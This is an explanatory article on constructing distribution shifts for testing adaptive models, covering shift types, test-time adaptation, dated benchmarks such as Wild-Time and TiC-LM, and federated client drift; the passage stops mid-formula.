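# Constructing and calibrating distribution shifts for evaluating adaptive models

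## What is a distribution shift, and what does a test of an adaptive model need?

A distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it receives later. Machine-learning models fit a rule to examples, and guarantees about the rule's performance hold only if new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. In practice, the distribution often changes, for example when hospitals buy new scanners, diseases spread or recede, or dust settles on cameras. An adaptive model keeps updating its parameters or internal statistics in response to new data after its initial training. Testing such a model requires data that also change, in an order and by an amount that the evaluator knows.

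Each input X, such as a chest X-ray, has a label Y, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every pairing of an input with a label. Nobody observes P directly, so the evaluator works with batches. A batch is a group of examples that the test treats as draws from one distribution at one step. A full test uses an ordered series of batches from distributions P_1, P_2, ..., P_T, and the series contains a sequential distribution shift if these distributions are not all the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) defines data drift in the same broad way, as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels over time.

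Treating each batch as a sample from a single distribution P_t is a simplification. A real stream of data can change halfway through a batch, so that the batch contains data from two distributions. Larger batches give a better estimate of P_t but are more likely to include a change.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

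Suppose a hospital has trained a pneumonia classifier on its own X-rays. The joint probability of an X-ray and a diagnosis can be split into two factors in two ways. The first multiplies the probability of the X-ray by the probability of the diagnosis given that X-ray, and the second multiplies the probability of the diagnosis by the probability of the X-ray given that diagnosis. The standard kinds of shift each hold one factor fixed and change the other.

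The hospital then replaces its scanner. The new films are sharper or darker, so P(X) changes. If the chance of pneumonia given any particular film, P(Y|X), stays the same, this is covariate shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection* and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) both give scanners as a typical cause. Accuracy can still fall, because a model fits the relation between film and diagnosis well only where it had plenty of training examples, and the new films may be unlike those examples. The effect can be large. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening system whose recall rate (the share of women called back for further tests) tripled after a software update to the mammography machine, with no change to the model.

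A new scanner may not cause a pure covariate shift, though. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add a third variable, the patient's unobserved true anatomy, and describe a scanner change as a change in how anatomy turns into an image. The same patch of grey might then indicate healthy tissue on the old machine and early infection on the new one, in which case P(Y|X) has changed too. The covariate-shift assumption holds only if any image that both machines could produce implies the same chance of disease on both.

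A winter outbreak can make pneumonia more common while the scanner stays the same and pneumonia films look as they always did. This is label shift (also "prevalence shift" or "target shift"): P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not, so the right answer for an ambiguous film changes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. By January, it labels 5% of patients positive. They suspect that the true rate would be higher, but 5% will do for a simple calculation. If a certain opacity appears in 80% of pneumonia films and 5% of the rest, then by Bayes' rule the chance of pneumonia given the opacity rises from about 1.6% in the training data to about 46% in January.

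Finally, the diagnostic criterion can change while the scanner and the patients stay the same, so that the same films receive different labels. This is concept shift, a change in the relation of labels to inputs. In its pure form, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) does not. In an example from Dombrowski and colleagues, a radiologist might have labelled a patchy haze in the lungs as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

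In the outbreak example, label shift changes P(X) and P(Y|X) as well as P(Y). With the numbers above, the share of films with the opacity rises from about 5% to nearly 9%. A definition of a shift therefore has to state which distribution stayed fixed as well as which one changed. Rotalinti and colleagues define covariate drift as a change in P(X) and target drift as a change in P(Y), with no further condition, so the outbreak counts as both. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, write that label shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, but that is the condition for covariate shift. Their experiments do produce label shift, because they resample the test set by label, which keeps P(X|Y) fixed. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, points out one special case in which P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can both stay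 fixed. When the input determines the label with certainty, changing the class proportions leaves P(Y|X) unchanged.

Which repairs can work depends on the kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues note that recalibrating a model's outputs often corrects for a change in prevalence, but may badly damage calibration if the cause was a new scanner. An adaptive model that does well on one kind of shift may therefore fail on another of the same size. Real events also mix kinds of shift. In Rotalinti and colleagues' example, vaccination against COVID-19 changed both how common the disease was and how infection related to death.

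### What an adaptive model receives, and when

Some adaptive models get nothing after deployment except the inputs themselves. The best-known method of this sort is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, built on entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. For a batch of B inputs and C classes, with p_ic the probability that the model gives to class c for input i, the mean entropy is

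L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p_ic log p_ic

A two-class prediction of 50/50 has an entropy of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and one of 90/10 has 0.33. As each batch arrives, Tent re-estimates the means and variances in the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through it. It then takes a gradient step that lowers L by changing only the scale and offset that these layers apply to each channel. The model becomes more confident on the new data, but the procedure doesn't check whether its predictions are correct. Later methods restrict the updates. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes one of them, EATA, as using only samples whose entropy is below a threshold. A simpler procedure, BN-adapt, re-estimates the means and variances without changing any learned parameters, so the definition of an adaptive model has to include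 internal statistics.

*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest account of how unlabelled inputs can help a model. It defines an adaptive model as a function of an input x and the distribution P(X) that x came from, and approximates P(X) with a batch of unlabelled inputs. In the paper's handwriting example, a single character could be a "2" or an "a", depending on the writer. The model misreads the character when given two unlabelled characters from that writer but reads it correctly when given fifty. The method relies on P(X) carrying information about P(Y|X), and Zhang and colleagues observe that the model gains nothing where the two vary independently. Pure concept shift is one such case. If the hospital changes its diagnostic criterion and the films stay the same, an unlabelled batch comes from the same distribution as last month's, so entropy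 minimisation cannot recover the new rule.

A model that learns online from labels doesn't have that limit. It predicts on a batch, receives the true answers, and updates before the next batch. Demand forecasting works like this, since tomorrow's sales supply the label for today's forecast. Evaluators have to score each prediction before they release its label, or the test will count memorised answers as adaptation. They also have to choose how long to delay the labels. In the pneumonia clinic, a confirmed diagnosis might take days or never come, so a test that releases every label immediately would overstate the model's performance.

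The remaining kind of model changes only when developers collect a new dataset, retrain the model, and release the result as a distinct version. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "adaptive" for this kind, as distinct from models that update with every sample or task. Developers may retrain because of a known change in the inputs, a drop in performance, or the arrival of enough new data. Because the model is fixed between releases, a shift that arrives just after one release lowers performance until the next, so a test has to state where the releases fall among the batches.

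### Why one before-and-after test is not enough

The obvious experiment is to measure a model's accuracy on shifted data, let it adapt, and measure again. Much early work on adaptation to unlabelled inputs did roughly this. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual protocol on ImageNet-C, a set of 75 corrupted copies of a standard photograph collection (15 kinds of corruption at 5 levels of severity). Evaluators adapted the model to each copy separately, starting from the original weights each time.

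Let A(i,j) be the accuracy of the model, as it stands after batch i, on fresh data from distribution P_j. A before-and-after test on P_j measures only two of these values, one for the original model and one for the adapted model. It doesn't measure how fast the model adapts. A model that recovers after two batches and one that needs two hundred can finish with the same score, though patients in the first two hundred batches would have fared very differently. The test also doesn't measure forgetting, which shows up in A(i,j) for earlier distributions, where j is smaller than i. Forgetting matters a great deal if the hospital sends its old scanner to a satellite clinic and keeps using the same classifier there. Finally, the test cannot detect damage that builds up over many updates. Press and colleagues say that an adapting model "collapses" when its accuracy falls below that of the same model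 without adaptation, and they found that existing benchmarks were too short to expose collapse in several methods.

A test needs the comparison in that definition at every step. The frozen model is the initial model, run on the same batches but never updated, and its accuracy at step t is A(0,t) in the notation above. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) measures both the gains and the failures of adaptation against this model. Without the frozen model, an accuracy that holds steady at 80% is hard to interpret, because the adaptive model may have adapted well to a difficult change, or the change may have been harmless.

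The frozen model shows what happens without adaptation, but not how much adaptation could achieve. To estimate that, the evaluator needs an oracle model, trained on ample labelled data from the shifted distribution. Suppose the frozen classifier scores 70% on films from the new scanner and the adapted one scores 80%. If an oracle reaches 82%, adaptation has recovered nearly all the accuracy it could, and the rest of the loss comes from the films themselves. If the oracle reaches 95%, most of the gap remains. This approach requires a lot of labelled data, since in principle every P_t needs its own oracle. The oracle's score is also an estimate of the achievable accuracy, not an upper bound, because an oracle trained on too few labelled films could do worse than an adapted model with a larger original training set.

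### What the designer chooses

Whoever builds the sequence has to settle the source of the change, its size, its order and speed, and the length of the whole.

The change can come from dated records, from differences between users or sites, or from deliberate alteration of the data. The source largely determines which kind of shift results, and keeping out the other kinds usually takes some work. For example, Burgon and colleagues simulated a changing patient population with chest X-rays from different repositories and types of machine. They gave every dataset equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, so that prevalence could not account for any change in accuracy.

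The size of a shift is easier to set than to measure. Roschewitz and colleagues vary the strength of a scanner shift by changing the proportion of test films that come from one of two machines. That proportion is the shift's nominal severity. The distance it creates between the original and shifted distributions has to be measured separately, as does the increase in task difficulty.

When there are more than two distributions, their order and the speed of change also matter. Data can move between the same start and end points suddenly or gradually, and can reverse direction along the way. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift in medicine typically takes five to ten years and abrupt drift takes days or weeks. For an adaptive model, however, the relevant speed is how much the data change per update, not per day or year. Press and colleagues therefore set the speed by the number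 of images at each small step of the change, using 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000.

Their runs are 7.5 million images long, ten times the length of the earlier benchmark they compare with. Runs this long are possible because they generate corrupted images at will. Evaluators with a limited set of real records have to choose between a longer sequence of batches and a more precise score for each batch. An archive of 100,000 films can be split into 100 batches of 1,000 or 1,000 batches of 100. The longer sequence allows ten times as many updates, so a slow failure has more chance to appear. But at an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error of each batch's score rises from about 1.3 percentage points to 4, which is enough to hide a modest drop at any single step.

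## How is a sequence of shifts cut from dated data?

An evaluator can build a sequence of shifts from dated records without altering any example, because the dates already put the distributions in order. The evaluator sorts the examples by date, divides the timeline into periods, and treats each period as a batch. A model then trains on the periods up to a cutoff and makes predictions for later ones. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) turned this procedure into a benchmark that later work has often borrowed from.

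*Wild-Time* has five datasets and six prediction tasks, because the hospital records are used for two of them. Yao and colleagues count seven datasets in one passage, probably including two that they discuss but left out because the shifts weren't gradual enough. The best-known dataset is Yearbook, which holds 37,189 portraits of American high-school pupils from 1930 to 2013. The model classifies each pupil as male or female, while hairstyles, clothes and the habit of smiling for the camera change over the decades.

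### Which date, and how wide a period?

A record can have several dates. In their task of sorting scientific papers by subject, Yao and colleagues dated each paper by its last update. A paper from 2008 that was revised in 2015 is therefore counted as a 2015 paper, which blurs the difference between the two years. Web archives have a similar problem, since the date often records when a crawler fetched a page, and the text may be much older. For an adaptive model, the most useful date is when the model could first have received the example.

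The width of each period is a compromise, partly because a narrow period leaves few examples for testing. Yearbook averages about 443 portraits a year, and Yao and colleagues hold out 10% of each training year, about 44 portraits, for testing. At an accuracy of 80%, a score on 44 portraits has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Testing on all 443 would still give a standard error of 1.9 points, so a real change of two points from one year to the next would be hard to detect.

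In *Seq-to-Final*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) regrouped the same portraits into eight periods, with seven covering a decade each and the last covering 2000 to 2013. Each period holds between 2,686 and 5,514 portraits, and testing on all of them lowers the standard error to between 0.5 and 0.8 points. The periods are also closer in size and number to the artificial sequences that Ji and colleagues wanted to compare them with.

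A decade of portraits is a mixture of ten yearly distributions, because hairstyles change within decades as well as between them. This conflicts with Ji and colleagues' assumptions that nothing shifts within a period and that the boundaries fall where the shifts occur. If a frozen model's accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 70% over ten years, its score for the decade is 80%, the same as for a model that stayed at 80% throughout. Shuffling the portraits within each decade also changes the task for an adaptive model, since it replaces 83 small yearly changes with seven jumps of uneven measured size.

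One way to choose the length of a period is to start from the precision needed. Measuring an accuracy of p with a standard error of s takes about p(1−p)/s² examples. At 80% accuracy, a standard error of two percentage points takes 400 portraits, or roughly one year of Yearbook, and a standard error of one point takes 1,600, or nearly four years. The evaluator can then split each period in half and run the frozen model on both halves. If the scores clearly differ, the period is too long. A period should also span whole cycles of any regular pattern, such as weekday and weekend traffic on a road.

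Imprecise dates sometimes limit how finely the data can be divided. MIMIC-IV, the hospital dataset, gives only a three-year range for each admission, to protect patients' privacy. *Wild-Time* therefore divides its hospital data into four periods, two before the cutoff and two after.

### Testing on both sides of a cutoff

Measuring a drop in performance requires an in-distribution score to compare with the score on later data. Yao and colleagues get the in-distribution score from examples they hold out at random in each training period (10%, or 20% for the hospital tasks). They get the later score from every example after the cutoff.

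The random split should put related examples on the same side. In the satellite-image dataset, the original training and test images come from different coordinates, so a model can't raise its test score by recognising a place it saw in training. The hospital tasks treat each admission as a separate record, so a patient who returns can appear in both the training data and the held-out set. That could raise the in-distribution score and exaggerate the drop. Each boundary year should also be assigned to only one period. The subset sizes that Yao and colleagues list for Yearbook add up to 828 more than the whole dataset, apparently because 1970 counts as both training and test data.

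*Wild-Time* has two protocols. Eval-Fix uses a single cutoff and reports the average score over the later periods, along with the score in the worst one. Eval-Stream moves the cutoff forward one period at a time and tests the model on the next K periods. With A(i,j) again standing for the accuracy on period j of the model as it stands after period i, and N for the number of cutoffs, the average is

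Avg_stream = (1/NK) Σ_i Σ_{j=i+1}^{i+K} A(i,j)

K is ten years for Yearbook and three for news headlines. Only Eval-Stream lets a model update during the test. Eval-Fix measures how a model's performance changes over time after its training stops. This is true even for "continual learning" methods, which train on the periods in date order but stop at the cutoff like the other methods.

Yao and colleagues report these Eval-Fix scores for ordinary training, which minimises average error and ignores the dates:

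| Task | Last training year | In-distribution | Later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 1970 | 97.99% | 79.50% |
| Land use in satellite images | 2012 | 58.07% | 54.07% |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 2013 | 73.00% | 61.33% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2013 | 90.89% | 72.89% |
| Category of news headlines | 2015 | 79.40% | 70.42% |
| Subject of scientific papers | 2016 | 53.78% | 45.94% |

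(AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The satellite cutoff follows the subset sizes in the appendix, as the main text gives a later year.)

The abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the in-distribution score. Only Yearbook and the mortality task come close to 20%.

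The worst-period score on Yearbook is 63.09%, about 16 points below the average of 79.50%. With about 490 portraits in each later year, the lowest of 43 yearly scores would fall about four points below the average by chance, even if the true accuracy never changed. Chance is unlikely to explain the remaining 12 points or so.

### What the choice of cutoff does to the drop

To choose each cutoff, Yao and colleagues tried splits ranging from 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing to 80% and 20%. They trained an ordinary model on each split and kept the split with the largest gap between in-distribution and later accuracy, so the drops in the table are the largest they found.

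The largest drop found across several cutoffs is partly real, because some cutoffs do fall just before a big change, and partly luck. Suppose the true drop is 10 points at each of five cutoffs, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 3 points. The largest of the five estimates will average about 13.5 points. Neighbouring cutoffs share most of their data, so the inflation would be smaller in practice. The choice of datasets also inflates the drop, since Yao and colleagues admitted only datasets with a substantial one. *Wild-Time* is good evidence that the passage of time can badly damage a model's performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens or how large a typical drop is.

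Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with twelve other methods and found none that was consistently more robust. Their choice of cutoffs strengthens this finding, because they picked the ones where ordinary training did worst, which gave the other methods a slight advantage.

Yao and colleagues also checked whether the later examples were simply harder. They trained a model on data from all periods, tested it on the same later examples, and found that accuracy recovered on five of the six tasks, reaching 94.57% on Yearbook. On hospital readmission it was 57.18%, below the 61.33% of the model that had never trained on the later years, so the drop on that task has no clear explanation. The five recoveries may also be overstated, because the later test set contains every example from its periods and they don't mention removing those used in training.

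An evaluator can avoid the selection problem by fixing the cutoff before looking at any later results, or by reporting results for every cutoff. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) report every cutoff. They divide the full portrait collection, which goes back to 1905, into 104 yearly slices and use 70% of each slice for training and 30% for testing. For each year, they train a model on the training data up to and including that year, then test it on every slice. The result is the full table of A(i,j), which they call a temporal drift matrix. Their "decay" is the average score on the last training year minus the average score on later years.

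Holzinger and Colletti ran 21 image models this way, with five random seeds each. Twelve were trained only on the portraits, and nine were pretrained encoders with fixed weights and a trained final linear layer. A large convolutional network, which builds its features from small patches of the image, fell from 92.7% to 79.0%. A small multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in spatial structure, fell only from 69.4% to 62.3%. The pretrained encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the architectures best at exploiting fine detail decline fastest because they learn features specific to the period they were trained on.

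The numbers support that conclusion less strongly than they first appear to. The convolutional network was still far more accurate than the perceptron on later years. The perceptron's accuracy also had less room to fall, since guessing gives about 50% on this task. As a share of accuracy above 50%, the convolutional network lost 32% and the perceptron 37%, while DINOv3-S, the encoder with the smallest decay, lost half.

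The ranking also depends on the cutoff. Among models trained up to 1944, the pretrained encoders lost the most of any family, an average of 21.4 points compared with 16.7 for the convolutional networks. With a cutoff of 1978, nearly all the models did better on later years than on 1978. The large convolutional network, for example, lost 16.8 points after the 1944 cutoff but gained 5.4 after the 1978 cutoff. The portraits of 1978 seem to have been unusually hard, so a study that used only that cutoff would have found no ageing.

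Averaging over every cutoff creates a different problem by including models trained on very few portraits. Only 732 portraits date from before 1930, so the models with the earliest cutoffs trained on about 500 at most. These models supply roughly a third of the scores in the average for later years, because an early cutoff leaves more later years to test on. Some of the measured decay must therefore come from tiny training sets. The test sets are tiny too. Every model's in-distribution accuracy for 1905 is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the test slice held ten portraits or fewer.

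The ranking of models also differs between Holzinger and Colletti's two text tasks. The encoder DeBERTa-v3 degraded the least over time of all 19 models when predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, but on scientific papers it lost 6.5 points of AUC, about twice as much as most of the others.

### How dated language benchmarks work

Text allows much longer sequences. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages published roughly monthly. The releases run from May 2013 to July 2024, and each is treated as one period. A language model trains on 110 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the first month, then on the other months one at a time, with the remaining tokens divided equally among them.

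Li and colleagues took care to keep later months from influencing earlier ones. They removed duplicate pages within each month but not across months, partly because a page with a few updated facts may look like a duplicate of its older version. They also left out a common quality filter because its developers had trained it on pages from all the months. They tuned their training settings on only the first ten periods, whereas *Wild-Time*'s cutoffs depended on results from the test years.

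Each month has its own held-out pages, with separate test sets for Wikipedia and for news sites. The score is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Some months are harder to predict than others, so Li and colleagues subtract the score of an oracle trained on all the months up to July 2024:

R(i,j) = E(i,j) − E*(j)

Here E(i,j) is the log-perplexity on month j of the model trained up to month i, and E*(j) is the oracle's. In one run, a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on new data had an average regret of −0.011 on the current month, 0.082 on past months and 0.145 on future months, where its perplexity was about 16% higher than the oracle's. When half of each month's tokens came from older months and the learning rate also shrank over time, the regret fell to −0.002 on past months but rose slightly to 0.154 on future months.

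Li and colleagues also build tests from other kinds of dates. They sort answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites by the month in which the asker accepted them. They divide programming manuals by software release, with 16 releases for NumPy and 11 for PyTorch. For Wikipedia, they separate passages that changed between two snapshots from those that did not, and score only the proper nouns, where changed facts tend to appear. Performance on a given month of this Wikipedia test sometimes peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl. Later text evidently keeps adding information about a period, so the date of a batch is only a rough guide to what a model can learn from it.

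Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, replace the single oracle with one for each year. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on every year of three web collections, with L(s,t) as the loss on year t of the model trained on year s, and computed the excess loss

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

The two models being compared have the same size and training-token budget, so the difference in their losses comes mainly from the mismatch in years. Excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years and was larger for models trained on the past and tested on the future than for the reverse. An evaluator who shuffles the dates, or tests backwards in time because older data are easier to find, will therefore tend to underestimate the loss after deployment. The method needs a training run for every year, which is practical only for small models.

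### What dates leave uncontrolled

Two periods can differ for reasons that have little to do with the world changing, and the simplest is the number of examples. *Wild-Time* has 1,687 satellite images from 2007 and 27,842 from 2012, so a model trained on everything up to 2012 has both newer data and many times more of it than a model trained only up to 2007. Drawing the same number of examples from each period makes the periods equal in size, as Li and colleagues do for every month after the first. However, no period can then contribute more examples than the smallest one has, and matching 2007 would mean discarding 94% of the images from 2012.

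Label proportions also change over time, in all of *Wild-Time*'s datasets according to Yao and colleagues. To isolate other kinds of shift, the evaluator can resample every period to the same proportions. Holzinger and Colletti instead change the score. Because five-star reviews dominate the Amazon data, they compute the error for each star rating and average the five results equally. Both methods give more weight to rare labels, whose scores are the noisiest. Using a fixed set of labels can also hide real change. For the headlines task, Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 of 41 news categories that appear in every year, but a deployed classifier would have had to handle the new categories too.

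Changes in how the data were collected are harder to remove. In all three web collections that Thomas and colleagues studied, the sharpest yearly change came in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage. The number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two, though the web itself may not have changed much. Li and colleagues also found that the shares of Wikipedia and news pages in their data dropped sharply that year.

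One way to limit the effect of a changing mix of sites is to follow a fixed set of sources. In the run without old data described above, regret on future months was 0.145 for the whole crawl, 0.099 for news sites and 0.059 for Wikipedia. Part of the shift in the full crawl may come from its changing mix of sites, but news sites and Wikipedia may also change more slowly than the rest of the web. However, a fixed set leaves out every site that appeared later.

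### When pretraining already covers the test period

A cutoff applies only to the data that the evaluator controls. Many models start from weights that someone else trained on a large body of text or images, some of which may date from the "future" part of the test. Yao and colleagues built their headline classifier on DistilBERT, a language model released in 2019, and tested it on headlines from 2016 to 2018. Their 2015 cutoff applied only to the final stage of training. All the text models in *Drift Happens* also build on pretrained encoders. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that their models lost so little performance on scientific papers because the encoder had already learned the later vocabulary.

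The problem is worse with current large models. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from 2026, on questions about news from 2007 to 2020. Accuracy rose with the year of the news, but all of that news predated the models, so the trend doesn't show how well they generalise to later events. In a test of adaptation, such leakage makes the frozen model stronger than it would have been at the cutoff, so updating appears less useful than it is.

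One remedy is to test only on material from after the model's training ended, which requires knowing when it ended. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check whether citations are genuine, includes 448 entries drawn from computer-science proceedings of 2024 and 2025. Developers had disclosed the training cutoffs of only some of the models, and for the rest *HALLMARK* inferred an upper bound from release dates and earlier models. Entries from late 2025 were new to every model, but earlier entries were new only to some. This kind of test also becomes outdated, because the next generation of models will have trained on the same material. And the period after the cutoff is too short to supply a sequence that spans decades.

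The other remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which does this with Polish text from before 1918, lists other examples. TiMaGPT is a set of twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, trained on news and on Wikipedia articles as they stood at the time. The old versions matter because the current version of an article created in 2010 may contain edits from 2020. ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT provide a model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

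Later stages of training can introduce information from after a model's cutoff date. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters trained on web text in date order. Its pipeline also filters out references to later events from the instruction data used afterwards, which removed about 15% of the largest instruction set. The filter can only remove references that it detects. The models are also much smaller than the ones most people use, so although they provide the cleanest evidence about ageing, they may not age in the same way as deployed models.

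## How is a sequence built from different users, clients or sites?

Many datasets without useful dates record where each example came from, such as the person who wrote a character, the phone that took a photograph or the hospital that made a scan. Each source g has its own joint distribution P_g(X,Y), so moving from one source to another is a distribution shift. The evaluator trains a model on some sources and tests it on others, with no source in both sets. The held-out sources can form a single sequence, in which the model receives one writer's characters and then the next writer's. Alternatively, each held-out source can have its own copy of the model and its own stream of batches.

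Unlike dates, writers and hospitals have no natural order. There are about 10^40 ways to arrange 35 writers, and a model that carries its updates forward may do well on one arrangement and badly on another. The evaluator should therefore run several random orders and report how much the scores vary.

### What a batch from one writer reveals

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues built a test of this kind from a collection of handwritten digits and letters that records who wrote each one. They dropped writers with fewer than 100 characters and assigned 262 of the rest to training, 50 to validation and 35 to testing. The task has 62 classes because upper-case and lower-case letters count separately.

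Their ambiguous "2" or "a" shows why the writer matters. P(Y|X) differs between writers, so any fixed rule must misread the character for some of them. An adaptive model can use the rest of the batch to work out the writer's style, s:

P(y | x, batch) = Σ_s P(y | x, s) P(s | batch)

Suppose there are two equally common handwriting styles. The ambiguous shape is always an "a" in style A and always a "2" in style B. An unmistakable angular 2 makes up 10% of characters in style A but only 2% in style B. If a batch of 50 characters contains five angular 2s, the probability of style A rises from 50% to over 98%, so the ambiguous character is almost certainly an "a". A batch of two characters will probably contain no angular 2s, in which case the probability of style A is 46%. The calculation uses no labels from the new writer, but the model must have learned which shapes tend to occur together.

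Adaptive risk minimisation trains the model to use this information. At each step, Zhang and colleagues take 50 characters from one training writer and let the model adapt to the images without their labels. They then use the labels to measure the adapted model's errors and change its weights so that the next adaptation works better.

Ordinary training averaged 80.1% accuracy across the 35 test writers. Recomputing the normalisation statistics on each test batch raised this to 81.1%, and training on single-writer batches as well raised it to 85.7%. A version that summarises the batch with a second network also reached 85.7%, but it reached only 81.5% when the training batches mixed characters from different writers. Grouping the training data by writer therefore accounts for much of the gain.

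Accuracy on the worst writer rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 72.6% with the best version. Chance alone doesn't explain the 62.9%, because with about 241 characters per test writer and a true accuracy of 80% for everyone, the lowest of 35 scores would be around 75%. The reported standard errors come from three training runs and don't include the uncertainty from having only 35 writers. If true accuracy varied between writers with a standard deviation of eight points, that would add a standard error of about 1.4 points to the average.

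Zhang and colleagues start from the same trained weights for each batch, so their test can't detect forgetting or a slow collapse. Detecting either would require the model to keep its updates from one writer to the next.

### Artificial clients from a Dirichlet distribution

Most image collections don't record who took each picture, so researchers often split the images into artificial groups. This is common in federated learning, where many devices or institutions, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their raw data. To imitate clients with different data, the researcher draws label proportions q_1, ..., q_K for each client and then picks images to match them.

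The usual source of these proportions is the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose density is

p(q_1, ..., q_K) = [Γ(Kα) / Γ(α)^K] Π_k q_k^(α−1)

Here the proportions are positive and sum to 1, Γ is the gamma function, and α is the concentration parameter. When α is above 1, the density is highest at equal proportions. When α equals 1, every set of proportions is equally likely. Below 1 the exponent is negative, so the density piles up where some proportions are close to zero. The average share of each class is 1/K whatever the value of α, and the variance is

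Var(q_k) = (K − 1) / [K²(Kα + 1)]

With ten classes and α = 100, a class's share of a client's data has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so each class makes up between 8% and 12% of nearly every client's data. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation is 21 points, and a typical client might have 72% dogs, 21% ships, 6% frogs and almost nothing else. If the researcher picks images at random within each class, P(X|Y) stays fixed and the clients differ only by label shift.

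A paper that reports only α leaves the size of the shift uncertain, because draws from the same distribution can differ widely. With ten classes and α = 0.1, about one client in seven has more than 90% of its data in a single class, while nearly one in four has no majority class. An experiment with five clients could easily draw a mild shift or a severe one.

The number of classes, K, also affects how skewed a client's labels are. The chance that two random examples from a client share a label is, on average, (1 + α)/(1 + Kα). At α = 0.1, this is 55% with ten classes, about the same as for a client with two equally common classes. With 200 classes it is 5%, about the same as for a client with 19 equally common classes. At the same α, an average of 44% of a client's labels would have to change to make all the classes equally common when there are two classes, 71% when there are ten and 75%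 when there are 200.

Small batches add sampling variation. If a class has a true share of 10%, its observed share in a batch of 32 has a standard error of about five percentage points, so even clients with α = 100 will receive visibly different batches. Some researchers instead use the Dirichlet distribution to divide each class among the clients, which gives the clients different amounts of data. A reproducible description therefore needs to include the procedure and the realised proportions as well as α.

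### When clients change at different times

So far each client has a fixed distribution. Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, add time by letting client c draw its data at step t from its own distribution P_c^(t)(x,y). A drift occurs at that client and step if

P_c^(t) ≠ P_c^(t−1)

Concept drift is "distributed" when the time of the change, or the distributions before and after it, can differ between clients. "Concept drift" here means any change in the joint distribution, including covariate and label shift. For example, a news story might change which word people type after a politician's name, but reach some users days before others.

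Staggered changes cause problems for a single shared model because, during the transition, it has to serve clients whose data follow different rules. Jothimurugesan and colleagues tested this with ten clients over ten steps, using artificial datasets in which the relation of labels to inputs changes. Their algorithm, FedDrift, keeps several models and groups clients that seem to need the same one. In CIRCLE-2, a task with two labelling rules, a single model that kept training without responding to drift averaged 88.4% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for both FedDrift and an ideal version given each client's current rule. On digit images with four rules, the single model scored 83.0%, FedDrift 93.8% and the ideal version 94.3%. On another task, SEA-2, a single model that discarded old data did slightly better than FedDrift. These averages leave out the steps at which drift occurs, so they measure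 how well the models recover but not how much accuracy they lose at first.

Jothimurugesan and colleagues also built streams from real groups and real dates, using the satellite collection behind *Wild-Time*'s land-use task. Each of five world regions is a client, each year is a step, and the labels are the ten most common types of building or land use. The mix of labels changed slowly worldwide but quickly in Africa, where the share of images showing places of worship fell and the share showing single-unit houses rose. After a large change in Africa in 2014, a model trained on the worldwide data scored 48% there and 66% elsewhere. Evaluators who sorted the images only by year would have missed the severe shift in Africa and seen only a mild one. FedDrift averaged 64.8% across regions and years, about six points above the best earlier method.

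### Giving each client its own destination

Park, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-ADE*, combine Dirichlet clients with gradual change. Their method, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, adapts to unlabelled data and sets each client's learning rate according to how much its latest batch differs from the one before. To test it, they move each client's distribution from a starting point Q_c^0 towards an endpoint Q_c^T:

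Q_c^t = (1 − w(t)) Q_c^0 + w(t) Q_c^T

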